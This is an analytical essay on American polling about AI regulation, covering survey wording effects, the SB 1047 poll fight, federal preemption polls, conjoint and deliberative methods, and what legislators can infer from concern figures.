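Some fears of computers faded with time, but others, such as worry about privacy, did not. It is too early to test whether worry about AI fades with familiarity, because ChatGPT is four years old, while the polls about computers that showed lasting worry about privacy covered more than 20 years.

AI also changes too quickly to become familiar. The chatbots people got used to in 2023 answered questions. By 2026, AI agents could work for hours on their own and act on other computer systems, which raises different worries. Personal computers also changed a great deal, but someone who feared word processors in 1985 would still have recognised one in 1995.

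Lasting concern about AI is hard to interpret. If worry came only from novelty, half of it wore off every year, and each year's new systems added 10 points, worry would settle at 20 points just after each new release (half of 20, plus 10). A yearly poll would then show a plateau like the one Pew found, even though nobody was responding to a real hazard. Real hazards that grow with AI's abilities could produce the same plateau, so it isn't evidence for either explanation.

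Even a clear fall in worry would not show that AI was safe. People lived and worked with asbestos for decades, but their familiarity with it did not reduce the cancers it caused, which took 20 years or more to appear. Some of the harms people fear from AI would also appear slowly, such as the loss of skills or of the entry-level jobs that train experienced workers. Others depend on systems that do not exist yet.

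## How polls on AI are used in law and policy

Public fear of AI can change the law whether or not it is well founded, because politicians, companies and campaigners cite polls when they argue about regulation. Louis Harris's polling figures on privacy reached Congress in much the same way in the 1980s. Today's arguments mostly rely on the percentage of people who support regulation, which is very high and hard to interpret.

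### What people say they want

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Ninety-one percent thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. A CBS News poll the same month found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new regulations. Earlier in the year, 65 percent of people told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

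People have much less faith in those who would regulate AI. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could be trusted.

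If Quinnipiac and Pew measured the same public, at least 53 percent of Americans (86 + 67 − 100) support mandatory standards but doubt that the government can regulate AI. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question may explain some of this overlap, because people may have pictured a body separate from both the government and the companies. Some of the doubt also depends on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. Laws usually outlast the administration that signs them, so the 67 percent who doubt the government can regulate AI is a weak argument against creating a regulator.

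### Questions that force a choice

Survey respondents can agree with a proposal without giving anything up, and they often support policies that conflict. In a 2025 survey for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least a third must have supported both.

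Pollsters can instead make people choose between two policies. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from a group that advocates stricter rules, did this with 1,007 likely voters in June 2026:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78 percent | 8 percent | 14 percent |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66 percent | 21 percent | 13 percent |
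| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63 percent | 17 percent | 20 percent |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63 percent of voters prefer a ban to no regulation. But only 21 percent chose a ban when they could have mandatory standards instead, so at least 42 percent chose it only when the alternative was no regulation.

The alternative to mandatory standards is often a voluntary agreement. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that President Trump announced one the day before Quinnipiac published its results. AI companies agreed to outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, and the government wrote no new rules. Quinnipiac had finished interviewing two days before the announcement, so the 86 percent it reported does not measure opinion of the agreement. Seventy-four percent of its respondents had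 little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that many would want more than a voluntary agreement.

Support for caution also depends on the alternative pollsters offer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Rutgers University found that 59 percent favored strict regulation and 25 percent favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. Support may have been lower in the Rutgers poll because "strict regulation" is a more definite commitment than careful development.

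In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks of AI in each area. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

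People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The other two features made a difference of only about three points each, in favour of governments and of international rules. These gaps understate people's preferences, because in three sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same aim and the choice could not reveal a preference between aims. If s is the share who picked the safety proposal when the aims differed, then

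0.12 = 4/7 × (2s − 1)

which gives s ≈ 0.61. The same calculation for the other two features gives about 53 percent, which is close to an even split. So about six people in ten put safety first when they had to choose. That is a clear majority, but well short of the 86 percent in Quinnipiac's poll, which mentioned slower development but did not make people choose between safety and innovation.

The preferences varied by country:

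| Country | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
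| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, preferred safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others, and more on having governments in charge.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that regulation in the major powers does not match what citizens want, and that the American approach, which favours innovation, industry and national rules, fits public preferences least. Their evidence supports this for the aim of regulation, but is weaker on who should make the rules and at what level, since Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the overall preference for governments over firms was small. None of the proposals included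 a drawback, such as higher costs or a delayed medicine. People also rated every kind of proposal above the midpoint on average, including rules that technology firms would develop, so many people seem to respond well to the word "regulation" whatever the proposal.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down, and the state attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. Both sides commissioned polls, which produced these results:

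| Poll (2024) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| May, for the lobbying arm of a group co-sponsoring the bill | 77 percent | – |
| July, by a group that favours regulation | 59 percent | 20 percent |
| Early August, by the same group | 65 percent | 25 percent |
| 9–12 August, promoted by the state Chamber of Commerce | 28 percent | 46 percent |
| Late August, by the group that favours regulation | 70 percent | – |
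| 13–14 September, written by that group with a critic of the bill | 62 percent | 25 percent |

The poll that the Chamber promoted is the outlier because of its wording. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the questions. Just before people answered about the bill, they read an estimate that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They then read that the bill would create a state agency to decide how AI models could be developed, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the state. The question included no argument for the bill.

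The American Prospect points out that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which is more than a small startup would typically spend. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, called the question a "push poll", designed to persuade people rather than measure their opinions. The Chamber replied that the language came from the bill. Even after the question's introduction, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill.

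The other side's wording was also slanted. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a law that would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. The survey included arguments from both sides, but few people would defend a company that fitted that description. The institute says its aims include shaping public opinion and pressing lawmakers to act.

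The September poll is the best of them, because the institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote it with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill. According to AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent supported the bill after reading arguments from both sides. On later questions, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents after weighing longer arguments, and the figures were 48 and 33 percent after people saw lists of prominent people and groups on each side. The bill was probably more popular than unpopular among people who had just heard about it, but no single percentage is very reliable. Measured support moved from 28 to 62 percent in about five weeks, mostly because of how the polls introduced the bill.

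Advocates timed their polls to the legislative calendar. The institute released its early August poll while the AI company Anthropic was asking for changes to the bill, and reported that Californians wanted the bill kept strong. The legislature made many of the changes anyway. The Chamber got its poll into a widely read political newsletter just before the final votes, but the Assembly still passed the bill, 41 to 9 in the first count. An earlier version had passed the Senate 32 to 1 before the rival polls of August, so the polls probably changed few votes.

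Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that it covered only large and expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He wanted rules for AI in high-risk settings instead, and he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies (Fortune, 2024). After the veto, a supporter of the bill quoted by the California State Senate again invoked the "vast majority of Californians". A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, after a group of experts he had convened published recommendations on regulating advanced AI.

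### Federal preemption of state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Opponents soon published polls. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* quotes the group's founder, who gave public opposition as one of three reasons to remove the ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. State officials from both parties had also objected, so the polls were at most one influence among several.

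The proposal returned in November, when a House leader suggested adding preemption to a military spending bill. Two polls from that month seem to contradict each other:

| Poll (November 2025) | For preemption or a single policy | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family policy group, on blocking state regulation through a military spending bill | 19 percent | 57 percent | 24 percent |
| Technology industry group, on a single national policy or 50 state policies | 71 percent | 29 percent | not offered |
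| The industry group's question again, after a series of arguments | 75 percent | 25 percent | not offered |

The first poll, from the Institute for Family Studies, mentioned the military spending bill in its question, so some people may have objected to attaching the measure to a defence law. However, the group's earlier poll in June, reported in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*, asked about the ten-year ban and found nearly the same result, with 55 percent against and 18 percent in favour.

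TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the industry poll, offered no "don't know" answer on its main question, although 11 to 22 percent of respondents chose that answer on many of the others. TechNet asked the main question twice, and in between, respondents read about a dozen statements against state laws and one sentence defending the states. Opinion moved by only four points, so TechNet's framing of the choice probably mattered more than the arguments.

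TechNet's summary also changes the meaning of one result. It reports that 68 percent of voters think state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI, but the question was about *national* security standards, which even strong supporters of state regulation might leave to the federal government.

If the two polls reached similar voters, at least 28 percent (71 + 57 − 100) wanted a single national policy and also opposed blocking the states. Someone could hold both views if they wanted a national minimum that states can add to, or wanted the states to act until Congress does. Neither poll asked whether Congress should block state laws before passing a national one, which was the choice it faced. The September 2024 poll in California came closer to that question, with 47 percent saying the state should take the lead if Congress remained inactive and 34 percent saying only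 the federal government should regulate.

Congress left preemption out of the military bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws despite the opposition in the polls. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the next attempt, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Around the time of its release, Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of the large technology companies, published polls of likely voters in both sponsors' districts. District polls are easier to use against a particular politician than national polls. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 16 percent would have preempted state laws. By late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), Congress seemed unlikely to pass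 any major AI law before the midterm elections.

### Mandate, unease or risk

People who cite these polls often treat them as a democratic mandate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told KQED that AI rules were "polling at astronomical rates", adding, "And so we're going to do it." In *Utah Poll*, Toscano and Bailey assure Utah lawmakers that the public would support strict regulation. The argument for this view is that support for some regulation persists under almost every change of wording, including forced-choice questions and questions written with opponents. A government that did nothing would be ignoring a preference about as clear as public opinion on a technical subject gets.

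Critics reply that polls record unease, not informed choices about particular laws. Polls on SB 1047 are good evidence for this, because a one-paragraph introduction turned a majority for the bill into a plurality against it. The preemption polls also support the critics. But the criticism applies much more to polls on particular bills than to polls on the general direction of policy, since voters can want AI models tested without knowing how to test them.

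Another objection is that officials should assess the danger itself, since the share of people who worry about an AI model doesn't change how dangerous it is. Similarly, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) urged Governor Newsom to judge SB 1047 by its actual text, which both supporters and critics had described inaccurately. The objection is strongest on technical matters, such as whether a safety test detects anything. But experts disagree widely about the risks of AI, and a technical assessment can't settle how much danger is worth accepting for faster progress, or who should bear it. Those are questions about values, on which the public's view counts as much as an engineer's.

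Public opinion is therefore a good guide to the aims of regulation but a poor guide to the means. Voters can decide on the means directly when a measure is on the ballot, and *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) reports that they did so on AI questions in November 2026. A ballot measure has a fixed text and real consequences, though campaigns describe it to voters much as the SB 1047 polls described that bill to respondents.

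### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

When people answer polls before they have thought about the subject, one remedy is to give them time and information. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets for longer and writes recommendations.

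Opinions can change a lot during a deliberative poll. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls of their customers. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent, and in 1999 the state passed a law requiring more renewable power. However, participants spend a weekend learning about the subject and other voters do not, so a legislator who follows the final result will face an electorate whose views are closer to the initial one.

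Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion is a more encouraging example. In 2017, 64 percent of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and in a 2018 referendum 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The match is partly luck, because the questions were different and the assembly, with under 100 members, had a margin of error of about ten points. Still, the assembly was a better guide to public opinion than many politicians had expected.

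Deliberation on AI has drawn out finer distinctions than polls usually do. In 2019 two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be accurate or able to explain its decisions, when it can't be both. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but thought explanations mattered at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice. A poll asking whether AI should explain its decisions would probably have found large majorities in favour, without showing how views differed between these uses. The British data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on them in its guidance for organisations that use AI.

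A group of 36 people is too small to show how common a view is. The results also depend on who sets the questions. In 2023 Meta paid for a deliberative poll, run with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford, in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. Most accepted chatbots with humanlike manners as long as users knew they were talking to AI. Meta had chosen the subject, and participants did not spend the weekend discussing whether the law should restrict chatbots. A legislature could avoid this problem by letting a bill's supporters and opponents write the briefing papers together, as Colson and Ball did with their questionnaire.

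### What a legislator can infer from a concern figure

In June 2026, Pew found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. A legislator who reads this can reasonably infer that voting for some regulation would not put her at odds with the public. Lundgren and Tallberg's results also suggest that her most worried constituents will want safety put ahead of innovation.

The figure probably applies to her district too, whichever party it favours. Republicans were at 49 percent and Democrats at 56, so a district with 60 Republicans for every 40 Democrats would be at about 52 percent, and one with the opposite mix at about 53. She would learn little more from a local poll on concern.

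A legislator can't infer from a poll figure that AI is dangerous, or which of its dangers is the most serious. The figure also doesn't show that people support a particular bill, would accept higher prices or slower medical research to get it, or will remember her vote at the next election. Even the question that found 86 percent support for safety standards mentioned only an abstract cost, slower AI development, which many people would count as a benefit.

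A legislator who wants to know what her constituents think of a bill has to ask about that bill. The question should describe it in words that both sides accept, name the most likely alternative and at least one drawback, and offer "don't know" as an answer. She could also split the sample randomly in half and give each half a different fair description. If support differed by 20 points between the halves, most people would not yet have an opinion on the bill, and she would have to rely on her own judgement of the risk.
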